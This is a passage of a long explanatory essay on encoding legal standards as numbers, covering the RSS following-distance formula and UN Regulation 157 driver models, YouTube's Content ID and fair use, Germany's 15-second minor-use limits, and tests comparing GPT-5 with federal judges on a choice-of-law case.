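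d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is its minimum braking and b_f is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives the distance it needs to stop. The last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. (The first three together resemble the stopping distance worked out for Montana's speed law.)

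Take two cars at 30 metres per second, which is 108 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, acceleration during it is 3 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², the calculation is

15 + 0.375 + 31.5² / 8 − 30² / 16 = 83.2 metres

If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term becomes 31.5² / 12 and the distance falls to 41.8 metres. Other assumptions change the answer about as much:

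| Response time | Rear braking | Front braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 s** | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83.2 m |
| **0.5 s** | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 41.8 m |
| **1 s** | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 66.0 m |
| **0.5 s** | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 53.1 m |
| **0.5 s** | 6 m/s² | unlimited | 98.1 m |

The formula does not determine which row describes a careful driver. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour in the first row and 2,300 in the second. Whoever sets the RSS parameters has to decide how much traffic to give up for a larger margin, which is the kind of judgment a jury makes about reasonable care. A reader who sees only the proof could easily miss that judgment.

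Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that assuming harder braking by the front car makes the model safer but the driving more defensive. At the extreme, the rear car treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. The researchers argue that regulators should set the model's values, and that these could differ for robots and people and for dry, wet or icy roads.

Given the parameters, the proof is sound and fairly simple. The rear car must brake as the definition requires whenever the distance becomes unsafe, and if it always does, it never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later study, formally verified RSS, including the case of two cars driving towards each other, and proved that cars avoid collisions while the stated assumptions hold. But if the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car in the second row may need another 6.25 metres that it does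 not have.

Even the rule "do not hit someone from behind" needed exceptions. If the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind, the rear driver is not to blame, and the same may be true if the front car reverses quickly into a parking space. RSS handles these cases with a separate definition for cars moving towards each other, under which both must brake and the one going the wrong way must brake harder.

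### The competent and careful driver of UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already sets some numerical limits for systems that keep a car in its lane without further input from the driver, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the limit is now 130 km/h. A system must also not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

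Some of its requirements are exact. The 2021 text, as reproduced by Lexploria, sets a minimum gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 26.7 metres. This is between the two distances that the RSS formula gives at that speed with the values used above, which are 32.6 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and 18.9 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². In conditions the regulation does not specify, the system must minimise risks at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

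An annex describes that driver with two mathematical models, as guidance on which crashes a human could have prevented. According to *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024), the driver in the first model reacts to a car in the next lane only after it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the two cars are less than two seconds from colliding, and the braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds. The regulation gives no reasons for these values.

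The second model predicts where both cars are going and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a crash seems imminent.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a slower car abruptly moved in front of a volunteer driving in the United States. They reconstructed each event from video, removed the volunteer's braking, and simulated each model's driving instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

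| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| **Events in which it braked** | 34 | 38 |
| **Typical (median) timing against the human driver** | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| **Crashes** | 3 | 0 |

The first model did badly when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its delay is fixed. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide and cars are 1.8 metres wide, a car in the middle of its lane can move 0.85 metres before it reaches the line. The model detects the movement at 0.375 metres and can brake 1.15 seconds later. By then, a car moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second will be about 0.1 metres over the line. At 2 metres per second, it will be 1.8 metres over, so the whole car will be in the next lane. A human driver would presumably react faster to the second movement because it looks more alarming.

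The second model had the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. In an earlier test on ordinary motorway traffic, it had often braked for cars that never left their lanes.

The sample is small and contains only one kind of incident. Nearly all the events it came from were near-crashes, in which the human drivers had by definition avoided a crash. But only three of the 685 events the researchers started with were crashes, so leaving those out cannot have made the human drivers look much better. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample probably resembles average drivers, or slightly worse ones. If so, a competent and careful driver should have done better than these volunteers, but the first model did worse.

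*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that an automated vehicle is supposed to outperform the reference driver. Faults in the reference driver therefore change what the law demands. If it reacts too slowly, the regulator may treat a crash as unpreventable when an ordinary person would have avoided it, and approve a car that fails to avoid it. If it brakes whenever a car in the next lane wobbles, the regulator may refuse a car that is as careful as any good human driver. The regulation seems to define competence and care numerically, but researchers could discover that the numbers were poor only by comparing them with how people drive.

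### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

Britain has kept "careful and competent" as its standard for driving and has so far declined to attach a number to it. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that this is already the legal benchmark for human drivers there. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers must take into account when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The statement must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

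The UK government published ten draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles on 17 June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government chose a level of safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, rather than "higher than" it. The principles mostly describe behaviour. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic laws, stay under control, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, and take "timely and contextually appropriate action" when it meets a hazard.

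The government asked the public what careful and competent driving is, but no clear definition emerged. People listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly. Participants in official workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, though they readily described what a careful and competent driver does.

Some respondents wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government refused because too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to produce statistically significant results soon, and because collision rates vary between types of road. In addition, collisions could be counted only after a minister had decided whether to authorise the vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had also rejected crash statistics as too slow to collect, but concluded that safety needs a formal model. The British government used a similar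 objection to justify keeping a standard that officials apply by observing how the vehicle drives.

Crash statistics can also be misleading when they compare a vehicle with the average driver. The government cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reporting that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. But that average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a vehicle could be safer than average and still less safe than a careful driver.

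To deal with this, under the draft's tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use data that sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, undistracted and obey the rules. That would be an average over only people who meet certain ideals, which looks rather like Tobia's hybrid. It could also be calculated, once somebody had decided which drivers to leave out. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering another approach, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This picks out a group of real people, but an assessor must still judge whether the vehicle drives as well as they do.

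The United Nations' draft regulation for automated driving systems in general takes a similar approach. It may come into force in early 2027, and requires safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver "as a general concept". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, and would not presume any one approach to be better. A manufacturer could therefore choose a model like RSS and defend its parameters, or rely on other evidence. Regulators could still reject a bad model, but two manufacturers may satisfy them with quite different ideas of care.

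### Whether meeting the model is reasonable care

Suppose an automated car keeps exactly the distance that RSS requires, with parameters a regulator has approved. The van in front hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly, decelerating faster than the model allows for, and the car runs into it. The van's driver sues the manufacturer for negligence.

The manufacturer can reply that the duty of care has never required anyone to guard against every risk. A regulator chose the assumptions in public before the accident, after considering how larger gaps would affect traffic, whereas a jury would choose them afterwards and risk hindsight bias. Different juries could also require different distances, and a manufacturer cannot program one car to satisfy them all. Cardozo's objections to Holmes's rule have less force here, because following another car is one of the most common situations in driving.

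Under an old principle of negligence law, neither following common practice nor obeying a regulation conclusively proves reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply one. If custom were a complete defence, an industry could set its own standard of care by collectively neglecting a precaution.

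Complying with a regulation may not be enough to show reasonable care. Illinois law required trains to sound a bell or whistle for a quarter of a mile before a crossing. Cardozo said in *Pokora* that the railroad's duty went beyond these signals if it knew that obstructions had made the crossing especially dangerous. Courts usually count compliance as evidence of care, but regulations are written for normal conditions and often set only a minimum.

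A different accident makes the principle easy to defend. Suppose the van has a ladder on its roof, held by one fraying strap, and the automated car follows 42 metres behind. A careful driver would drop back or change lanes. The distance formula takes speeds, braking and a response time as inputs, none of which changes when the strap frays. If the ladder comes off and injures someone, the manufacturer can prove that the car kept a safe distance as RSS defines it, but that does not answer the complaint. Regulation 157 also allows for this, because it separately requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

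The ladder example does not defeat the manufacturer's argument in the case of the tree. The complaint about the tree concerns one of the model's own assumptions, and a jury that wanted a longer gap would be disagreeing with the regulator about a question the regulator had considered, whereas nobody had considered the ladder. It would be sensible for a court to presume that a car which met a well-tested model had taken reasonable care over the matters the model covers, and to let the injured person show that something unusual called for more. The quality of the testing should also count. A manufacturer that relied on the first driver in Regulation 157 would be in a weak position if the plaintiff pointed to the three crashes that real drivers had avoided.

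An opponent could say that even this gives the regulator too much, because a jury could apply Hand's formula to the choice of 6 m/s² over 4, weighing the delay from longer gaps against the crashes they would prevent. A manufacturer with records of millions of journeys could estimate both far better than Pokora could have estimated his chances at the crossing. But the jury would be setting a following distance for every car with that software on the evidence of one collision, and the drivers delayed by longer gaps would not be in court.

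## Copyright exceptions in upload filters

American copyright law relies on courts to decide whether a person who copied a work without permission made fair use of it, just as a court hearing a lawsuit over a crash can look at how that driver behaved on that road. But much copying now happens on platforms such as YouTube, which use software to check uploads. The software measures how much of an upload matches a protected work, and the match serves as a proxy for unfairness, much as a short following distance serves as a proxy for carelessness.

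### The four factors of fair use

The US Copyright Act lists four factors that a court must consider: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work; the amount and importance of the part the user took; and the effect on the work's value or potential market. The Act does not set the weight of each factor.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to simplify this test. The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", and an appeals court had presumed that the parody was unfair because it was commercial. The justices unanimously reversed. Most of the Act's examples of fair use, such as criticism and news reporting, are usually commercial too, so the presumption would have counted against nearly all of them. The justices held that the statute requires case-by-case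 analysis instead of bright-line rules, and that courts must weigh the four factors together.

The parody shows why a court can't score the factors separately. A parodist has to copy enough for listeners to recognise the target, often its most memorable part, so how much copying is too much depends on the purpose. The more a use transforms the original by giving it a new meaning or purpose, the less its commercial character counts against it. Lost sales count against a parody if people buy it in place of the original, but not if they stop buying the original because the parody has made it look silly. The justices sent the case back without declaring the song fair, partly to get evidence about the market for rap versions of Orbison's song.

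The amount copied is the easiest fair-use factor to measure, but it decides very little by itself. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that a magazine had acted unfairly when it printed about 300 words from former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of 200,000 words, partly because it had taken the heart of the book. A year earlier, the court had held that people could fairly record whole television programmes at home to watch later. No threshold for the amount copied can produce both results, because the court found 0.15% unfair in one case and 100% fair in the other.

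### What Content ID measures

YouTube's main filter is Content ID. A copyright owner with access to it supplies reference files, which are recordings or videos in which the owner claims copyright. YouTube turns each file into a digital fingerprint, scans uploads for matches and automatically makes a claim when it finds one. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the owner's settings determine whether a claim blocks the video, runs advertisements on it for the owner's benefit, or only tracks who watches.

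The owner also decides how large a match has to be. According to YouTube's *Best practices for references*, the owner can set a length or percentage of the upload, a length or percentage of the reference file, and whether the match must be in the sound, the picture or both. The owner may also send doubtful matches to a person. A policy with invented numbers might be:

```
IF   matched_seconds(upload, song) >= 20
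AND  match_type = audio
THEN monetize
```

If a ten-minute review shows 30 seconds of a two-hour film, the match covers 5% of the review and 0.4% of the film. If someone else uploads the same 30 seconds with nothing added, the match covers 100% of the upload. A studio that acted only on matches covering at least half of an upload would therefore act against the clip but not the review. But if a comedian sang new words over a song's original backing track, the whole upload could match, as a pirated copy would.

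Content ID does not compute any of the four factors:

| Factor | Nearest thing Content ID measures | What a court would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose and character** | nothing | whether the upload criticises, mocks or merely repeats the work |
| **Nature of the work** | whether the match is in sound or picture | whether the work is factual or creative, published or unpublished |
| **Amount and importance** | seconds or percentage matched | how much those seconds matter to the work, and to the use |
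| **Effect on the market** | nothing | whether people watch the upload instead of paying for the work |

Fair use is considered only if the uploader disputes the claim. The claimant then has 30 days to release the claim or uphold it. If the claimant upholds it, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to respond and can prevail only by filing a formal removal request, which takes the video down and puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. The uploader can answer with a counter-notification, and the video goes back up unless the claimant starts legal action within ten business days. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* explains that the claimant reviews both the dispute and the appeal because YouTube cannot determine which uses qualify for an exception. No independent person therefore has to consider fair use before the case reaches a court.

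### What the dispute figures show

In 2025 Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. That year 4,454 copyright owners used the system. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. The last stage, where the copyright owner had to sue or drop the claim, was reached by 10,698 claims. Fewer than 1% of these, or at most 106, led to a lawsuit.

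YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a sign that the system works. It adds that in the second half of 2023 uploaders disputed 0.97% of the claims that copyright owners made manually but only 0.42% of the automatic ones. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), which introduced the first of these reports, also stressed that disputes over automatically detected claims were rare. A record company could add that most people who put a hit song behind a holiday video know they had no permission, so they have nothing to dispute. Owners also chose to earn money from over 90% of claims in 2025, which usually leaves the video online. Some critics complain that Content ID catches too little. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised clips that drew more than 250 million views, including a newly released Disney film.

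Still, the dispute rate says little about how many claims are wrong. Let r be the share of all claims that uploaders successfully dispute, and s the chance that an uploader who faces a wrong claim disputes it and wins. If every successful dispute concerned a wrong claim, then

share of claims that are wrong = r / s

For 2025, r is 0.51% × 67.42%, or about 0.35%. If every wronged uploader disputed the claim and won, 0.35% of claims were wrong. If only one in ten did, 3.5% were wrong, and if one in a hundred did, 35% were. The published figures are compatible with all three because they do not include s. The assumption about successful disputes is also doubtful, because an uploader wins if the claimant fails to reply within 30 days, and some of those claims may have been valid.

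There are reasons to think s is well below 1. Uploaders who earn nothing from a video lose little when advertisements appear on it, while those who live on such videos have more to lose from a strike than from giving up a month's revenue. YouTube reports that in the second half of 2023, 94% of uploaders who lost a dispute did not appeal, though some of them presumably accepted that they were wrong. The digital rights group EFF calls life under Content ID a "Culture of Fear", based on case studies of well-known video critics. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes EFF's description of creators who give up revenue or re-edit lawful work until the filter accepts it. Their experience matters because they are the people most likely to make fair use, but it does not give a value for s across billions of claims.

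Researchers could learn more about upload filters by uploading material whose legal status they already know. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand private videos and found that the matching technology was advanced. Testing fair use the same way would require a large set of parodies and reviews on which courts had ruled, but too few of these disputes reach court to provide one.

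### Burk on how a filter changes the norm

Burk (2019), in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, accepts that some copyright exceptions look programmable. For example, American law lets a nonprofit agricultural organisation have music performed at its annual fair, and a computer could perhaps check this from location data and event listings. But to add the four factors of fair use to the filter, somebody must first choose a model of the market, decide what weight to give the percentage copied, and sort works and uses into categories. Burk thinks machine learning would only move these choices into the selection and preparation of data. A program trained on past judgments would detect patterns that tend to accompany findings of fair use, which is not the same as finding that a use is fair.

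The fair use standard also changes over time. Transformative use became central only with *Campbell*, 18 years after Congress put fair use into the statute. A program that had accurately learned the earlier decisions would probably have given too much weight to commercial purpose. Its owners could update it, but Burk expects updates to introduce new divergences from the law, because engineers also change software for unrelated reasons.

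Burk's main argument is that people would, in time, come to understand fair use as whatever the filter lets through. Users learn what it accepts and change what they make. Their changed behaviour becomes the data for the next version, and courts, schools and businesses may come to share the same expectations. Geddes (2020), in *How Digital Platforms Sustain Technofeudalism*, likewise argues that filters displace decades of case law and move the power to decide from courts to companies.

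This could change the law itself through the fourth fair use factor, which considers harm to a work's market. American courts have sometimes counted lost licence fees as such harm. If reviewers routinely let studios take the advertising revenue from 30-second clips, a studio can argue that a market in such clips exists and that an unpaid clip damages it. The argument should fail for criticism, because the Supreme Court recognised no market for licences to criticise a work in *Campbell*, but it would be stronger for other uses.

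Burk offers a mechanism and a warning but does not measure how much anyone's beliefs have changed. The warning does fit creators' incentives. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*, reports that creators outside the European Economic Area can now clear a claim by replacing the song with an AI-generated instrumental. The swap would ruin a video that makes fun of the song, but many other creators will find a free replacement easier than arguing about the law.

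### Screening for clear cases

One answer to Burk is that a filter can be useful without deciding the hard cases. American judges briefly endorsed this in a case about Stephanie Lenz, who had posted 29 seconds of her baby dancing to a Prince song that was playing in the background. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that Universal, the music company, had to consider fair use before it demanded the video's removal, and suggested that software could do part of the work:

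```
clear_copy(upload) IF picture_matches(upload, work)
                   AND sound_matches(upload, work)
                   AND nearly_all_of_upload_is(work)
```

People would then review whatever the program did not flag. The baby video would have gone to a person, because its footage matched no copyrighted work. The judges removed the passage from their final opinion in 2016, so it has no authority, but the method is sensible.

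It also has a weakness unrelated to fairness, because a match shows that two files are alike but not who owns them. YouTube describes a news channel that supplied a reference file containing NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against everyone who had used the footage, including NASA. NASA's own upload could have met all three conditions. Since one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, a person should probably check the files before the filter uses them, as well as the doubtful matches afterwards.

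*Fair Use and Machine Learning* (McJohn and McJohn, 2019) suggests using decision trees, which show the steps behind each prediction. An uploader could then see which supposed fact had counted against her and contest it, which answers a complaint about secrecy. Burk could still object that someone chose the tree's categories, though that choice is easier to correct when everyone can see it.

Another reply is to use numerical limits only in the user's favour. The filter leaves extracts below the limit alone, and longer ones still get whatever consideration the law requires. Germany has tried a version of this safe harbour, under pressure from European law.

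### What the Court of Justice required

European copyright law has a list of exceptions instead of a general fair use standard. Under Article 17 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, a large platform is liable for its users' infringing uploads unless, among other things, it has made best efforts to obtain licences and to keep out works that their owners have identified. The same article protects quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, and forbids platforms from blocking lawful uploads.

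Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the duty to keep works off platforms, arguing that it forced platforms to filter uploads and so violated freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, April 2022), the court agreed that large platforms would have to filter but upheld the provision because of its safeguards. It held that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content and so could block lawful uploads. It added that a platform cannot be required to block an upload if, to find it unlawful, the platform would have to make its own legal assessment, including of the copyright exceptions.

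No program can tell every parody from every copy, so the first requirement looks impossible to meet on its own. The second makes it workable by covering cases of doubt. If the platform would have to think about whether a video is a parody, the video should stay up. But someone still has to set up the filter to recognize doubtful cases, and the judges did not say how.

### Fifteen seconds in Germany

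Germany's Copyright Service Providers Act, in force since 1 August 2021, had already supplied numbers. The composers' alliance ECSA gives the limits for what the Act calls minor uses:

| Material | Limit |
|---|---|
| **Film or video** | 15 seconds |
| **Sound** | 15 seconds |
| **Text** | 160 characters |
| **Photograph or graphic** | 125 kilobytes |

The use must also be non-commercial or bring in only insignificant income, and authors remain entitled to payment. The upload must contain less than half of the other person's work, though it may show a whole image, and must combine the borrowed material with something else. The Act then presumes that an exception covers the use. The platform has to leave the upload online until it has dealt with any complaint from the copyright owner. An impartial person must decide the complaint within a week. A longer extract can get the same treatment if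 the user flags it as lawful, for example as a parody.

An earlier draft from the justice ministry went further, proposing a new exception for non-commercial uses of up to 20 seconds of sound or video, 1,000 characters or 250 kilobytes, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *In copyright reform Germany wants to avoid over blocking* (2020). This rule would have made any non-commercial 19-second clip lawful. The Act as passed only presumes that a 14-second clip is lawful, and the owner can still prove that it isn't a quotation, a parody or anything else the law permits.

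The table below shows how this works for four non-commercial uploads, assuming that nobody has a licence and that a copyright owner has set Content ID to block any match of ten seconds or more.

| Upload | Content ID | German Act | Likely legal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 seconds of a hit song behind a holiday video** | blocked | stays up unless a complaint succeeds | probably unlawful |
| **40 seconds of a song in a parody** | blocked | stays up if flagged, unless a complaint succeeds | lawful |
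| **Two-second sample, looped in a new track** | perhaps no match | stays up unless a complaint succeeds | depends on what the track does with it |
| **Whole film** | blocked | no presumption | unlawful |

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *All you need is dialogue* describes the real dispute behind the two-second sample. A 1997 hip-hop track looped two seconds of a 1977 Kraftwerk recording, and the litigation has lasted more than two decades. On 14 April 2026 the Court of Justice used the case to define pastiche. According to Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026), the new work must evoke an earlier one while being noticeably different from it, and must use the earlier work's characteristic elements in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU* explains that the maker's intention does not matter if someone who knows the earlier work would recognise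 the pastiche.

The length of a clip doesn't show whether it is in dialogue with the original. The 1997 track was a commercial release, so the presumption for minor uses would not have helped it, but a teenager who shared a similar track without making money would be well under the 15-second limit. The German filter could let her upload it at once, and a person could judge the question of dialogue if Kraftwerk complained. The judges did not write their test with such a reviewer in mind, but it suits one because it depends on what a listener familiar with the original would hear.

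The Act only partially encodes the exceptions. A program that applies it determines only whether an upload may stay online while nobody has yet decided whether it is a parody or pastiche. To do that, the program mostly needs to measure time, count characters and check file size. The income condition is less exact, and a flag records the user's own judgment that the use is lawful. The 1986 nationality program made a similar assumption about good character, but Germany's version is safer because someone who disagrees with the assumption can have a person examine it.

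The limits are still crude. A photograph qualifies at 120 kilobytes and fails at 130, although saving it at lower quality doesn't change why someone posted it. People who know the limits can cut their clips to 14 seconds. When the presumption is wrong, it first harms the copyright owner, and a week can matter a good deal if the clip shows last night's winning goal. The Act partly addresses this by letting a trusted owner have an upload blocked immediately after a person has checked it. The owner must declare that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the upload online would seriously damage the work's commercial value. Under Content ID, a wrong block first harms the uploader, who may have to wait 30 days for an answer from the company that made the claim.

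## Language models deciding under a rule and under a standard

Germany's 15-second limit replaced part of an open-ended test with one number for every clip. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) predict that lawmakers will no longer have to choose between rules and standards because machines will be able to work out a separate answer for every situation. This was speculation when they circulated a first version in 2015. Researchers have since given language models the same cases as human judges, under a rule and under a standard, and compared the results.

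### An instruction for every situation

In Casey and Niblett's scheme, the legislature enacts only a goal. Machines predict which actions would serve the goal in each situation and turn the predictions into a huge catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives. When a citizen faces a legal choice, a device sends her the command that fits. She knows what to do before she acts, as under a rule, and the command takes account of her circumstances, as a standard would. Kaplow would call a micro-directive a very detailed rule, but the scheme adds something new because prediction would produce that detail with little effort.

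Under such a scheme, Montana could have replaced "reasonable and proper" with a number on the dashboard that changed with the road and the weather. Suppose the legislature wants to minimise the total cost of travel time and crashes, and the cost in dollars of driving 100 miles at speed s is

cost(s) = 100 × v / s + c × (s / 60)⁴

Here v is the value of an hour of the driver's time, and c is the expected cost of crashes over the journey at 60 mph. With invented figures, the cheapest speeds are:

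| | An hour is worth $20 | An hour is worth $40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry road (c = $5)** | 66 mph | 76 mph |
| **Rain (c = $10)** | 58 mph | 66 mph |

With enough data on crashes, a machine could estimate c. It could also estimate what drivers would pay to save an hour, but that would not settle whether the law should use that figure, or whether a surgeon's hour should count for more than a tourist's. Doubling the value of time raises the speed by the same proportion as a dry road does. A legislature that gives a machine a goal has to decide how to value time or leave that decision to a programmer.

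Lawmakers could instead have the machine learn the goal from past decisions. The machine would repeat whatever mistakes the courts had made, and it would have little data on situations that seldom reached them. If everyone obeyed the dashboard, courts would also stop ruling on reasonable speeds, and the machine would be setting limits for new kinds of car from rulings about old ones.

Drivers would also find it harder to contest the law. Rudy Stanko could argue before two juries and seven justices that 85 mph was reasonable for his car on that road. A driver who exceeds the limit shown on her dashboard can only deny that she did so, unless the law lets her challenge the prediction or the goal behind it, and for that she would probably need data that only the state holds. She does know the limit in advance, which Montana's drivers did not. But if a court made the state justify the limit whenever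 a driver objected, much of the burden of the old standard would return.

A command that arrives at the moment of choice also does little to help people plan. The taxpayer who moved to Ireland knew a year ahead how many midnights she could spend in England. Under a micro-directive, she might have learned only each evening whether she could stay another night.

According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, Re and Solow-Niederman expect machine adjudication to change what people value in law. They contrast "equitable justice", in which judges use limited discretion in individual proceedings, with "codified justice", the routine application of standard procedures. People who got used to codified justice might no longer mind losing the chance to argue. Burk made a similar prediction about fair use and upload filters. Neither prediction has been tested much yet.

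### Sixty-one judges and a car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, tested how far rules and standards constrain real judges. They gave 61 US federal judges realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. Both parties lived in one state, but the accident happened in the other. The choice mattered because a cap on damages could prevent the injured person from receiving full compensation.

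The experimenters told some judges that they sat in Wyoming and others that they sat in South Dakota. Wyoming uses a rule, *lex loci delicti*, which selects the law of the place where the wrong happened. South Dakota uses a standard from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law, which selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A court considers where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live, and where any relationship between them is centred, and weighs these connections by their importance. Klerman and Spamann scored the answers as follows:

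| Court | Accident in | Both parties live in | Law scored as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wyoming** | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| **Wyoming** | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| **South Dakota** | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| **South Dakota** | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

They also varied whether the injured person or the defendant was more sympathetic, which should make no legal difference. That gave eight versions of the case, with seven or eight judges for each.

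About 77% of the judges in Wyoming followed the rule, but fewer than half of those in South Dakota reached the answer scored as correct. In a summary published by Lutzi (2023), the experimenters write that judges who should have used the standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident anyway. Sympathy had no detectable effect. But in a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law* describes an analysis of real vehicle accident cases that also found some evidence of bias towards plaintiffs in both federal and state courts.

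These results point to a problem with training a machine to learn the law from past decisions. If judges like these had made the decisions, it would learn to use the Wyoming rule in South Dakota and to avoid caps on damages.

The difference between the rule and the standard is less certain than it looks from the percentages. If about 30 judges decided under each, the 77% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In their 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann claimed "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the abstract of the published version they reported "at best weak evidence" of this.

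### GPT-5 on the same case

In *Silicon Formalism*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the accident case to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-5 reached the outcome scored as correct every time, while the judges did so about half the time overall.

| | Wyoming's rule | South Dakota's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal judges** | about 77% | under 50% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

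Two lines of code would have achieved the same score as GPT-5:

```
applicable_law = law_of(accident_state)  if the court is in Wyoming
               = law_of(home_state)      if the court is in South Dakota
```

GPT-5 had to work out the answer from prose, an achievement beyond the nationality program of 1986, which needed people to translate the statute into code first. But a perfect score does not show whether GPT-5 weighed the connections or just treated a shared home as decisive. To find out, researchers could vary the strength of the connections, for example by having the parties live in Nebraska but work together in Kansas, where they crashed. The experiment varied only the court, the two states and the sympathy, none of which makes the standard harder to apply.

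The scoring also assumes that South Dakota's standard had one correct answer in this case. The law of the shared home state is probably the better answer, but for personal injuries the Restatement presumes that the law of the place of injury applies unless another state has a more significant relationship. A judge who applied the law of the accident state may have forgotten the standard, or may have considered the shared home and found it too weak to displace the presumption, but the scoring counts the decision as wrong in either case.

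Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but acknowledge that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives her. This defence is much weaker in Wyoming, where about 23% of the judges departed from a rule that left them nothing to weigh.

The experiment also compares one model with 61 judges. Each judge decided the case only once, so the experiment did not test whether the same judge would decide it the same way again. Asking GPT-5 repeatedly is more like asking one judge repeatedly, and one decision-maker would be expected to agree with itself more than 61 agree with each other. If GPT-5 were wrong about South Dakota's law, it would probably be wrong in every case, and an appeal to another copy would not correct the error.

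Two other features of the comparison may have favoured the model. Federal judges normally have law clerks to research technical questions like this one, and a clerk might have stopped some of them from overlooking Wyoming's rule. Klerman and Spamann had also released a draft by August 2019, so GPT-5's training data may have included discussions of the experiment.

### The war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran had earlier tested an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on a different case, taken from an experiment with judges. In that experiment, reported in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal, with invented briefs that focused on one easily understood legal issue. They varied a weak precedent and the defendant's legally irrelevant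 personal characteristics. The law professors they surveyed expected the precedent to have the larger effect. According to *Decision-making* (2017), the precedent had no detectable effect, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one.

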